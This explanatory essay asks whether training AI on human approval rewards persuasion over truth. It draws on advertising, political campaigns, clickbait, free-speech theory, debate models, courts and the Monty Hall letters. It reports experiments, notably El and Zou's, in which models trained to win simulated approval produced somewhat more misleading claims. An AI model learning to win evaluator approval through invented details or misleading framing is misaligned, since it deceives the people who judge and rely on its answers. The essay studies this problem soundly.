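All these participants were paid volunteers who spent a short time in a text chat, and most of the results are self-reported beliefs. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The donations, although only £1 was at stake, and the persistence of some effects make it less likely that this explains all the results. In a follow-up to the 2026 comparison with human experts, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. The human persuaders' effect on opinions had disappeared, as had the effects of both the AI and the canvassers on donations.

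The fading of persuasive effects matters a great deal for elections but much less for training, because the evaluator judges an answer right after reading it. For training, it matters more whether people pay attention to accuracy. Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators to find errors and paid them for catching any. The participants here had no such instructions or pay, so people who are trying to judge correctness might do better than they did.

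The biggest difference between these experiments and approval-based training is that the researchers told the AI to persuade and chose its side. Even the Llama models that selected their replies by predicted belief change couldn't switch to the side with better evidence. A chatbot answering a factual question, by contrast, can often win approval by giving the right answer. The experiments show that people can find false claims convincing and that pushing a model to persuade can make it less accurate, but not how often a model would learn to mislead people if it were free to choose the true side.

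## What do advertising, campaigns and clickbait show?

Advertisers, political campaigns and publishers chose messages by how people responded long before anyone trained an AI system on approval. They measure success in purchases, votes or clicks, which a false message can win as easily as a true one. They usually can't switch to the side with better evidence, since an advertiser, for example, has a particular product to sell, but they can choose between honest and misleading messages.

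### Advertising

To find out whether an ad works, an advertiser can show it to a random half of a large group and compare what the two halves buy. The ad's effect is usually tiny compared with the ordinary variation in what people spend. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 field experiments on digital ads for US retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with an interval that wide may be unable to tell whether a campaign lost half its cost or made a healthy profit.

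This limits the optimization pressure on ads. If advertisers can barely tell from sales whether an ad works at all, they can't tell which of two slogans works better, so they have to rely on faster signals, such as clicks, or on their own judgment.

Sellers also have reasons to avoid false claims that would persuade buyers. In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and a customer who feels cheated can shop elsewhere next time. Both restraints are stronger when someone can check the claim. A buyer soon learns whether a phone case fits but may never learn whether a vitamin helped.

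Ski resorts provide unusually direct evidence that advertisers exaggerate less when customers can check their claims before buying. In *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (2016), Zinman and Zitzewitz found that resorts reported substantially more fresh snow at weekends, when exaggeration could attract more visitors. The exaggeration fell sharply after a phone app made it easier for skiers to share the real conditions, especially at resorts with better phone reception. Deceptive advertising was already illegal, and skiers could already see the snow once they arrived, but the app let other people find out before they bought a ticket.

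### Political campaigns

Campaigns want votes. Because ballots are secret, experimenters usually contact a random selection of voters and later survey them about their choice. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 field experiments and found an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose. Their nine new experiments on personal contact with voters also found an average effect of zero.

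Kalla and Broockman found exceptions in two rare circumstances. Some campaigns persuaded people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Others persuaded people when they contacted them long before the election and measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded.

Testing can help a campaign find the voters it can persuade. The canvassing organization Working America ran early experiments to identify these voters. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state it gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations this way than by relying on polls, past experience and intuition.

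Campaigns also test the messages themselves. In 2018 and 2020, Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns hired the company Swayable to run 146 randomized experiments on 617 video ads. Online participants watched either an ad or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The average ad raised support by 2.3 points in 2018, 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and 1.2 points in other 2020 races.

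The ads' true effects had standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points in these three groups, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects a 2024 analysis of the experiments. These differences were quite large relative to the average effect, and it was common for an ad to be 50% more persuasive than average. But the researchers estimated that ads have roughly a hundredth as much effect outside a survey. An effect that small would be hard to distinguish from zero in almost any field experiment, so these results are compatible with Kalla and Broockman's.

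Tiny effects can still matter when millions of people see an ad. The researchers simulated campaigns that would normally gain one vote for every $200 spent on advertising. A campaign with $1 million that tested its ads first gained about 1,600 votes on top of the usual 5,000. A campaign with $5 million gained about 15,200 on top of the usual 25,000. These figures assume that the best ad in a survey is also the best on television, which is plausible but largely untested.

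It is unclear whether this selection made the ads less truthful, because the researchers didn't check the ads' accuracy. They did record features such as tone, emotion, whether an ad gave facts and whether it cited a source for them. None of these consistently predicted an ad's effect on vote choice from one set of races to the next, so citing a source didn't reliably help or hurt a campaign.

### Clickbait

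Publishers get faster feedback than campaigns and can test much more often. The website Upworthy ran 32,487 experiments between January 2013 and April 2015, according to *The Upworthy Research Archive*. In each one, Upworthy randomly showed visitors different combinations of headline and image for the same story, and editors then chose the winner to publish widely.

A headline can attract more clicks without being false. *When curiosity gaps backfire* describes one of Upworthy's first successes, a video originally captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". The founders changed the caption to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views. The new caption makes no false claim and attracts viewers by withholding what the video is about.

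*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of the experiments, covering 53,699 headlines. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to only about 1.42%. The wording as a whole could matter much more. In one example from the paper, two headlines for the same story had click rates of 0.92% and 0.21%.

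Robertson and colleagues didn't measure accuracy either. A negative headline may be as accurate as a positive one. But a site that always picks the bleakest defensible wording could give regular readers a false picture of the world even if every headline is accurate. People also click before reading the article, so a headline can attract clicks whether or not the article delivers what it promises.

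The technique may have become less effective over time. Upworthy's later stories drew fewer clicks than its earlier ones, and Robertson and colleagues conclude that its headlines worked best while the style was new. Readers may have learned to discount the headlines, but the stories and the audience could also have changed. Other publishers had copied the style by then, and in 2016 Facebook announced changes to its recommendation algorithms to curb clickbait, according to *Linguistic effects on news headline success*.

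Social media companies select whole posts in a similar way when they rank them by how likely users are to react. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. Twitter's algorithm showed people more posts that were emotionally charged and hostile to their political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, though it may also have reinforced echo chambers.

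So the choice of measure matters even when the same people provide the feedback. The paid comparisons used in RLHF are closer to stated preferences than to clicks, which is mildly reassuring. Thumbs-up ratings from a chatbot's users probably fall between the two.

### Models trained to win customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did measure whether messages became more misleading as they became more popular, though with simulated audiences. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article provided.

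For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people picked the one they would buy, vote for or like. GPT-4o-mini played all 20. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both versions. The results of the second method were:

| Setting | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged as misleading, before and after training |
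|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

(If training made no difference, a model would win 50% of contests. GPT-4o did the flagging.)

Approval rose in all six cases, and misleading messages became more common in five. Populist language in campaign statements increased from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal behaviour became slightly more common but remained below 2%.

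The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which make the harms sound larger. The "188.6% more disinformation" is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The abstract pairs that 14.0% with a 6.3% increase in "sales", which are wins in head-to-head comparisons, but the two figures come from different training methods. Its election figures combine results from different models.

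The measure of disinformation is also crude. GPT-4o flagged any campaign statement or post with a number or other quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. This counts a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere as disinformation, and it misses falsehoods without numbers. El and Zou checked each kind of flag by hand on only 10 flagged and 10 unflagged messages. That is too few to show how often honest messages get flagged, which matters when only 1 or 2% of messages are flagged.

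El and Zou's examples suggest that the false claims had more than one cause. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After the first kind of training, the pitch described "high-quality materials", and after the second it described the case as silicone, which wasn't in the product description. That detail may well have helped sell the case. But in a post about a bombing, the trained model gave the death toll as 80 when the article gave it as at least 78, and two extra deaths seem unlikely to earn more likes. Errors like this could be a byproduct of adding more specific details, as Hackenburg and colleagues suspected of the false claims in political conversations. El and Zou didn't test whether messages with invented details were more likely to win.

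### How much a simulated audience can show

One AI model played the simulated people using short biographies, some of which described film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The simulated people never received the product, discovered that a claim was false or complained to a regulator. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication.

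The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city), training generally raised approval by at least as much as it had with the biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language still became more common, with average relative increases of 18% and 19%, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't increase on average. This is evidence that a model can win more approval without inventing more facts, and that whether it does so depends partly on the evaluator.

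El and Zou also tested sales pitches from the second version of Llama on 38 real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The simulated audience preferred it in 55.9%. So training on simulated approval can also win real approval for sales pitches, though there was no similar test for campaign statements or posts. The participants only said which of two descriptions made them more likely to buy, and they had no way to discover an invented detail.

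### Why AI training may differ

The record of human persuaders is reassuring in some ways. Well-funded campaigns with professional help have usually failed to change people's votes, and clickbait seems to have lost some of its power as people got used to it. If persuasion were easy to optimize, these industries should have had more success.

Part of the explanation is that their audiences are hard to reach and persuade. Voters in a general election have often made up their minds, and they can ignore an ad or forget it by election day. An evaluator has to read the answer and often has no prior opinion. That situation is much closer to the Swayable surveys, where ads had roughly a hundred times their estimated effect in ordinary viewing.

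Human persuaders also try very few messages. Upworthy commonly asked its editors for 25 headlines per story and tested about four, the same number as a typical Swayable experiment. If ad effects follow a bell curve with the spread found in the Swayable data, and testing always identifies the best ad, the best of four would be about 50% more persuasive than the average ad. The best of 25 would be twice as persuasive as the average, and the best of 1,000 about 2.7 times as persuasive. Producing 1,000 ads would cost $15 million at the $15,000 per ad assumed in the campaign simulations, whereas a language model can draft 1,000 answers for very little money.

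Unlike a television ad, a chatbot can adapt to the person it is talking to, which may give it a further advantage. The evidence is mixed. Personal information barely helped models persuade people in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the models trained by Williams and colleagues learned to target susceptible users.

The restraints on sellers may not carry over to training either. A seller who lies risks losing customers or being sued, but a model in training is penalized for a false answer only if the evaluator catches it, though developers can also penalize errors they discover by other means, as the phone app exposed the ski resorts. OpenAI's systems blocked El and Zou from training a model on election content but allowed training on sales and social media content. Evaluators may also be slower to adapt than Upworthy's readers were. Human raters can learn to recognize a trick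 they see often enough, but a reward model will keep rewarding the trick until developers retrain the model.

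## Does truth win in open competition between speakers?

Most advertisers and campaigns have rivals who would gain by exposing a false claim. According to an old idea, such rivalry favours the truth because listeners who hear all sides will end up believing whoever is right. If that were generally true, the remedy for a misleading persuader would be to add another on the opposing side. Debate between AI systems is based on the same reasoning.

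### Milton, Mill and Holmes

John Milton wrote *Areopagitica* (1644) against an English law that required a licence to print a book. He asked, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" But he accepted that the authorities might punish some books after publication, so he was a little less confident that truth would win than his question suggests.

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) bases its case for free discussion more on the fallibility of censors than on the power of truth to win. Mill argued that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute, when they may be wrong. He added that even a false opinion can contain part of the truth, and that people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the reasons for them.

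The market metaphor comes mainly from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). The Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 against Jacob Abrams, who faced 20 years in prison for distributing pamphlets against US intervention in revolutionary Russia (ABA Journal). Holmes argued that the best test of an idea's truth is whether it can "get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He called this theory of the Constitution an experiment. Taken literally, his test is close to approval-based training, which also rewards whatever gets accepted.

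People who cite these three writers often merge three different claims:

- In an open contest, listeners come to believe the true side.
- Listeners get closer to the truth in an open contest than under censorship.
- Truth wins eventually, though it may lose many times first.

Mill held a version of the last claim. He thought that later generations would generally keep rediscovering a suppressed truth until conditions allowed it to take hold, though he denied that truth always survives persecution. His claim has no deadline, so it is hard to refute and of little use to an evaluator who has to give a verdict today.

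The claim that competition serves truth better than censorship does is easier to defend. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) describes a simple version of a model by Besley and Prat, in which a government wants to bribe every newspaper to suppress a damaging story. Any paper that refuses will have the story to itself, so each bribe must at least match the full revenue from the story. If that revenue is $3 million and silence is worth $10 million to the government, it can afford to bribe three papers but not four.

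Gentzkow and Shapiro compare this with the Pentagon Papers, an internal government history of the Vietnam War. When a court stopped the *New York Times* from printing excerpts in 1971, the *Washington Post* began printing them instead. This shows that competition can get facts published, but not that readers will believe them.

Some defenders of free speech make none of the three claims. An essay from FIRE, an American free-speech organization, points out that belief in a flat Earth persists despite overwhelming evidence against it. The essay defends free speech mainly as a way for people to find out what others really think.

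### What the audience is buying

Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, examine the thesis that people will hold more true beliefs if only market forces regulate speech. They argue that the thesis is wrong about what markets maximize. Even a perfectly competitive market supplies only what buyers are willing to pay for, so if buyers want entertainment or reassurance, competition will supply those more cheaply. Imperfections in real markets weaken the thesis further. Joo similarly argues in *The Worst Test of Truth* that laws on mail fraud and securities are based on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth, and therefore regulate information in markets more strictly than elsewhere.

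Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) model this in *The Market for News*. In their example, official figures show that unemployment has risen from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quotes a gloomy economist and leaves out the earlier figure. Another announces a turnaround, quotes a cheerful strategist and mentions only the small increase. Neither report contains a falsehood, but they leave opposite impressions.

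In the model, a newspaper receives data d and adds a slant s, so that it reports n = d + s. A reader who expected b gets this much satisfaction from a paper with price P:

satisfaction = u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here u is the basic value of reading a paper, χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ measures how much they dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. If all readers share the same belief, the slant that pleases them most is:

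s = φ(b − d) / (χ + φ)

Suppose unemployment rose by 0.2 points, readers expected a rise of 1 point, and they dislike slant as much as they dislike having their expectations contradicted. The best-selling report then leaves the impression of a 0.6-point rise, halfway between the data and what readers expected. A monopolist would choose this slant, and so would each of two competing papers, so competition would only lower the price. If readers care only about accuracy (φ = 0), neither a monopolist nor competing papers slant the news. In this model, accuracy therefore depends on the audience and not on the number of speakers.

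The result changes when readers disagree. Competing newspapers then divide the readers between them and slant towards opposite extremes. Most readers get worse information than before, but a conscientious reader who buys both newspapers can offset one bias against the other. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that variety among readers improves accuracy more than competition does.

An evaluator, like a conscientious reader, hears both sides. But if raters share a prejudice, two AI systems competing for their approval have the same incentive to cater to it as two newspapers whose readers share a prejudice.

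### When speakers can hide evidence but not forge it

The best-known theoretical case for competition assumes that listeners can verify any evidence a speaker presents, so a speaker may withhold evidence but can't invent it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask when a decision-maker can learn the truth under this assumption from people who only want to influence the decision.

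Suppose a city is considering a new model of bus. In five test drives, its fuel savings over the current buses were +4, +2, +1, −3 and −9 litres per 100 kilometres. The average is −1, so the new bus uses more fuel and the city should reject it. The city council naively averages the results it sees, without considering that there may be others. The manufacturer wants approval, a rival wants rejection, and both know all five results.

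| What happens | Average the council calculates | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Only the manufacturer speaks, showing +4, +2 and +1 | +2.3 | Approve |
| Only the rival speaks, showing −3 and −9 | −6 | Reject |
| Both speak | −1 | Reject |
| Both speak, and the manufacturer adds a forged result of +10 | +0.8 | Approve |
| Both speak, but the council misreads −9 as −2 | +0.4 | Approve |

When both sides speak honestly, the council learns every result without needing expertise or suspicion, because any result that hurts one side helps the other. Hearing only the rival would also lead the council to the right decision in this example, but the rival would have argued for rejection even if the bus had been excellent.

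The result depends on the speakers having opposed interests. If the second speaker were a dealer who also wanted to sell the bus, both would hide the two bad results. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition isn't generally sufficient when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that it can be if the speakers' interests are opposed enough. Gentzkow and Shapiro's more general condition is that, whatever the facts are, at least one speaker must want the audience to know them, and the audience must hear every speaker.

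One example is Crédit Mobilier, a nineteenth-century scandal over bribes to mainly Republican congressmen. Democratic and independent newspapers reported more of the key facts, while some Republican papers called the story a lie. Many people at the time read several newspapers, so readers in large cities could piece the facts together. Someone who read only a Republican paper was much less likely to learn them.

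A more sophisticated council might not need the rival. If it knew that there had been five tests and that the manufacturer wanted a sale, it would assume the worst about any missing result. The manufacturer would then do better to reveal the −3, and the council would infer that the one result still missing was terrible. This reasoning requires the council to know what evidence exists, which a non-expert often doesn't.

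### Forgery, silence and cost

The forged test in the table changes the decision even though the rival has shown the council every honest result that helps its case. The rival could respond with a forged −10, which would bring the average back below zero, but the decision would then depend on which side is willing to forge more extreme results.

*Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two speakers who know the truth perfectly and want opposite decisions. Each can misreport the truth, but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The decision-maker then chooses between two options. The model has equilibria in which she always chooses correctly, but they require her to hold strange beliefs. If she receives an unexpected report, she must assume that one of the speakers has deliberately harmed himself.

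Under more sensible beliefs, each speaker sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. The decision-maker can tell from conflicting reports that someone is lying, but not always who, and she sometimes chooses wrongly. If the two speakers are evenly matched, she follows whichever report is more extreme. When the penalty for lying rises steeply with the size of the lie, big lies are more common than small ones.

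What the decision-maker learns therefore depends heavily on how much the speakers lose by lying. She learns the truth if they cannot lie, but nothing from them if they lose nothing by lying and their interests conflict. The form of the decision also matters. Vaccari contrasts his result with a model by Emons and Fluet in which the decision-maker can choose any number, such as an amount of damages. In that model, both sides exaggerate by predictable amounts, so she can subtract the exaggeration and recover the truth.

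Listeners can also reach false conclusions when no one lies. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, study "cursed" buyers, who don't realize that a seller's silence about quality is bad news. Neither competition between sellers nor the presence of savvier buyers necessarily protects them, and a campaign to educate consumers can even encourage exploitation. The bus example avoids this problem because the rival reveals what the manufacturer leaves out, which a seller who only advertises its own product doesn't do.

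Adding speakers can even leave the audience less informed. Kartik, Lee and Suen show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* that the effect depends on whether lying or disclosing evidence is costly. Each speaker expects other people's evidence to pull the audience towards the truth anyway, so any one message matters less. This reduces the benefit of lying, which helps the audience. But if disclosing evidence costs money, it also reduces the benefit of disclosure, and the audience can learn less than it would have from fewer speakers.

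Adding speakers helps most when each brings separate evidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each supporting report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Five independent reports raise the odds to 243 to 1. If five newspapers reprint one report, the odds should rise only to 3 to 1, or 75%, but a reader who mistakes the reprints for independent reports will be over 99% sure.

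### Choosing which questions to investigate

In the cases so far, the evidence already exists, but speakers often decide which evidence to produce, for example by commissioning a study. Kamenica and Gentzkow gave a well-known example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor chooses the forensic test and must report its result honestly. With no test, the judge would convict nobody. The prosecutor's best choice is an imprecise test that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. Anyone the test implicates is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60 people, half of them wrongly, without making any error of reasoning.

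If the defence can commission tests too, it can order one that clears the 30 innocent people. Whenever some uncertainty remains, one side would gain from resolving it, so in equilibrium the judge learns who is guilty. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, show that greater competition tends to increase the information revealed in such settings. This requires the strong condition that every speaker can choose any test, including one that builds on the other side's tests.

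*Competition in Persuasion*, by Wu and Ye, reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played similar games. A lone speaker used blurry tests, as the theory predicts, and listeners went along with them. When a second speaker could respond, the two revealed more in total, and the first speaker used blurry tests less often. The theory's main assumption is that speakers can't falsify their results. The participants couldn't, so the experiment supports the theory where that assumption holds.

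### Groups solving problems

Psychologists have tested a small-scale version of Milton's claim by asking whether a group adopts the right answer once one member has it. They often use the Wason selection task, in which participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on the back. Most people choose E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could.

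In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil found that 9% of students solved this puzzle alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If a group succeeded only when at least one member would have solved the puzzle alone, about 40% of groups would have succeeded. So discussion seems to have helped people find the answer as well as recognize it, though the experiment had only 20 groups.

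Mercier and Sperber use such results in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) to argue that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. On their account, people produce lazy, one-sided arguments for their own views but examine other people's arguments more strictly, so arguing helps people who disagree reach the truth. Trouche and colleagues found support for the claim about stricter examination in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). They showed participants their own earlier arguments as if someone else had written them. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the arguments, and they rejected bad ones more often than good ones.

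The puzzles in these studies have answers that one person can prove to another. Laughlin and Ellis listed the conditions for this in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986). The group must share a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information. The person with the right answer needs the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it, and the others must be able to recognize a correct demonstration.

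Groups do much worse when the information is split among their members. In "hidden profile" experiments, each member knows some facts that the others don't, and the best choice becomes clear only when the group combines these facts. Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 25 years of these experiments in 2012 and found that such groups were eight times less likely to find the best choice than groups whose members all had the full information. Members tended to discuss what everyone already knew. They had no opponent with a reason to bring out the rest, which an adversarial procedure is supposed to provide.

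### Courts

In an adversarial trial, each side gathers and presents evidence for its own case, while in an inquisitorial trial, an official investigates on behalf of the court. Thibaut, Walker and Lind compared the two methods in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). They led some participants to expect a particular verdict, then presented the same evidence in one of the two ways. Adversarial presentation reduced the influence of the expectation.

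The following year, the same researchers had law students act as investigators who could acquire facts about a case one at a time. When most of the facts were against their client, adversarial investigators searched harder than inquisitorial ones, and the evidence that reached the court made the case look more evenly balanced than it was. A motivated opponent therefore turns up more facts, but a listener who assumes the truth lies about halfway between two advocates will be too generous to the weaker case.

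*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) compared how well the two procedures uncovered hidden facts. The adversarial procedure did better when the less informed side had some clue about what its opponent was hiding. When that side had no clue, it didn't know what to ask, and the inquisitorial procedure did better. In the bus example, both companies know every test result, which is the most favourable case for an adversarial contest.

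### News and corrections on social media

In open competition between millions of speakers, by contrast, false news has spread faster than true news. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter that fact-checking organizations had classified as true or false. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The researchers suggest that people shared false stories more partly because they were more novel. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so people were responsible for the difference.

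This is evidence that truth doesn't reliably win attention, but weaker evidence that it doesn't reliably win belief. Fact-checkers choose stories that are already spreading and in dispute, which leaves out most ordinary news. Juul and Ugander showed in 2021 that true and false stories spread in much the same pattern when cascades are the same size, so the false ones may just have been a little more contagious. People also retweet things they don't believe. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues found in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021) that participants were much better at telling true headlines from false ones when asked about accuracy than when asked what they would share. Prompting people to think about accuracy improved what they shared.

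Community Notes, the correction system on X (formerly Twitter), changes the rules under which speakers compete. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful, which makes it harder for a note to succeed by pleasing one side. In 2024, researchers examined a sample of public notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them accurate.

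Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that attaching a note to a misleading post also reduced further reposts by almost half. But most proposed notes never get enough agreement to appear, and those that do often appear after the post has done most of its spreading. Chuai and colleagues found in 2024 that introducing the system had not significantly reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, probably because the notes came too late. An accurate and persuasive correction can therefore fail because the false claim has already spread.

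### Which conditions help the truth

Competition helps most when listeners can check the evidence themselves. When they can't, even perfectly informed opponents can leave a judge unsure whom to believe, as in Vaccari's model. A demonstrable answer is especially strong checkable evidence, which seems to be why one student who chose the right cards can win over a group.

A motivated opponent matters more when the facts are scattered or one side wants to hide them, if the opponent knows where to look. None of this helps much if the audience prefers to hear something other than the truth. Paying evaluators for correct verdicts can make them want accuracy more than a newspaper's readers do, so an audience that wants the truth is probably the easiest condition to arrange. Checkable evidence is harder to provide, because people most need help with questions whose evidence they can't assess. An opponent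 would have to break that evidence into parts they can assess.

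## Why must an honest AI system persuade too?

An evaluator who hears every side and can follow the evidence still starts with an opinion about which answers are likely, and some true answers sound wrong. If the evaluator rejects those answers, approval-based training teaches a model to stop giving them. Developers can't solve this by forbidding AI systems to argue for their answers. A model that can state its answer but not argue for it wins approval when the evaluator already finds the answer plausible, so training would reward it for saying what sounds right.

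### The odds against a surprising truth

Bayes' rule shows how large the handicap can be. It gives the effect of evidence on a person's credence, which is how probable they think a claim is. The rule is simplest in odds:

odds after = odds before × factor

Suppose an evaluator gives a surprising truth a credence of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. If the evidence in an argument is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 10 to 49, which is still only about 17%. A plausible falsehood that starts at 60% needs much weaker evidence to convince the evaluator.

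| Answer | Credence before | Factor | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising truth | 2% | 10 | 17% |
| Plausible falsehood | 60% | 2 | 75% |
| Surprising truth | 2% | 147 | 75% |

If the evaluator approves each answer as often as they believe it, the falsehood earns a reward more than four times as often as the truth, even though the truth came with a much better argument. Without arguments, the falsehood would earn a reward 30 times as often.

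The evaluator in this example reasons well. Most claims that seem 2% likely are false, and an evaluator that approved every claim whose probability reached 17% would approve about five false claims for each true one. But a model that correctly identifies the surprising claim as true gains nothing from doing so unless it can convince the evaluator.

The model could offer more arguments. Two independent arguments that each multiplied the odds by ten would raise the credence to 67%, and three would raise it to 95%, if the evaluator read that far. The model's reputation could help too. If the evaluator knew that the model made such claims 15 times as often when they were true as when they were false, its word and one such argument would raise the credence to 75%. But the same reputation would make its falsehoods more believable, and approval-based training is a reason to doubt that the model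 deserves it.

### The Monty Hall letters

In September 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's puzzle in *Parade* magazine. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, which hide one car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then offers the contestant the remaining door. Vos Savant advised switching.

Marilyn vos Savant estimated that she received 10,000 letters about her answer to the Monty Hall problem. Most disagreed with her, and close to 1,000 of the critical letters came from people with PhDs (Tierney, 1991, *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*). In a follow-up column, she counted 92% of letters from the public and 65% of those from universities as against her (quoted by Weiner in *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*).

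She was right, as long as the host always reveals a goat and offers the switch. If the contestant picks door 1 and the car is there, the host can open either of the other doors, so he opens door 3 half the time. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1, so switching wins two times in three.

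That argument is short and complete, but many experts rejected it. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor, told vos Savant "You blew it!" and insisted that the two remaining doors were equally likely. Critics kept writing even after she defended her answer in several more columns. Scientific American's *Let's make a deal* reports that many professionals failed to grasp the solution even after seeing it. In *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes' Theorem*, Vazsonyi recalls telling Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, that the answer was to switch. Erdős rejected a proof and accepted the answer only after a computer simulation, according to Utah State University's *The Monty Hall Problem*.

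Playing the game worked better. Tens of thousands of students tried it at vos Savant's suggestion and reached her answer. Tierney played it with Monty Hall, the former host of the show that inspired the puzzle, and won the car in four of ten rounds when he kept his first door and eight of ten when he switched. Many of the academics eventually accepted her answer too, though it is unclear how many did so because of experiments. Sachs wrote to vos Savant again to concede and called the episode "an intense professional embarrassment".

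Those 20 rounds favour vos Savant's answer over Sachs's by a factor of only about five, which would raise a credence of 2% to about 9%. But anyone can play more rounds, and about 90 would typically supply the missing factor of 147. The players also don't have to trust vos Savant or follow her reasoning.

People watching a demonstration do have to know its rules, because whoever runs it can mislead them by secretly controlling which cases they see. Hall noticed that the puzzle as printed never required the host to offer a switch. He played again, offering one only when Tierney had picked the car, so Tierney lost every time he followed vos Savant's advice to switch. In one round Hall offered him up to $5,000 not to switch. As Hall intended, the offers made Tierney surer that the car was behind the other door, so he switched and got a goat.

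Many surprising truths can't be tested so quickly. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift, but most geologists accepted the idea only in the 1960s, after sea-floor surveys produced new evidence. If a model had told geologists in the 1930s that continents drift, most would have disapproved of its answer.

### Where explanation ends and manipulation begins

If honest systems have to change people's minds, developers need a way to tell explanation from manipulation. Suppose an AI system correctly tells someone that their old gas heater is dangerous enough to justify buying a carbon monoxide alarm, but they ignore the statistics it cites. The system then searches real cases, picks the story of a family who died in their sleep, and tells it vividly. The person buys an alarm. Every statement was true and the person is safer, but one story is weak evidence of how common such deaths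 are.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that on this account a belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Noggle's 2025 version defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can include giving in to pressure against one's better judgment.

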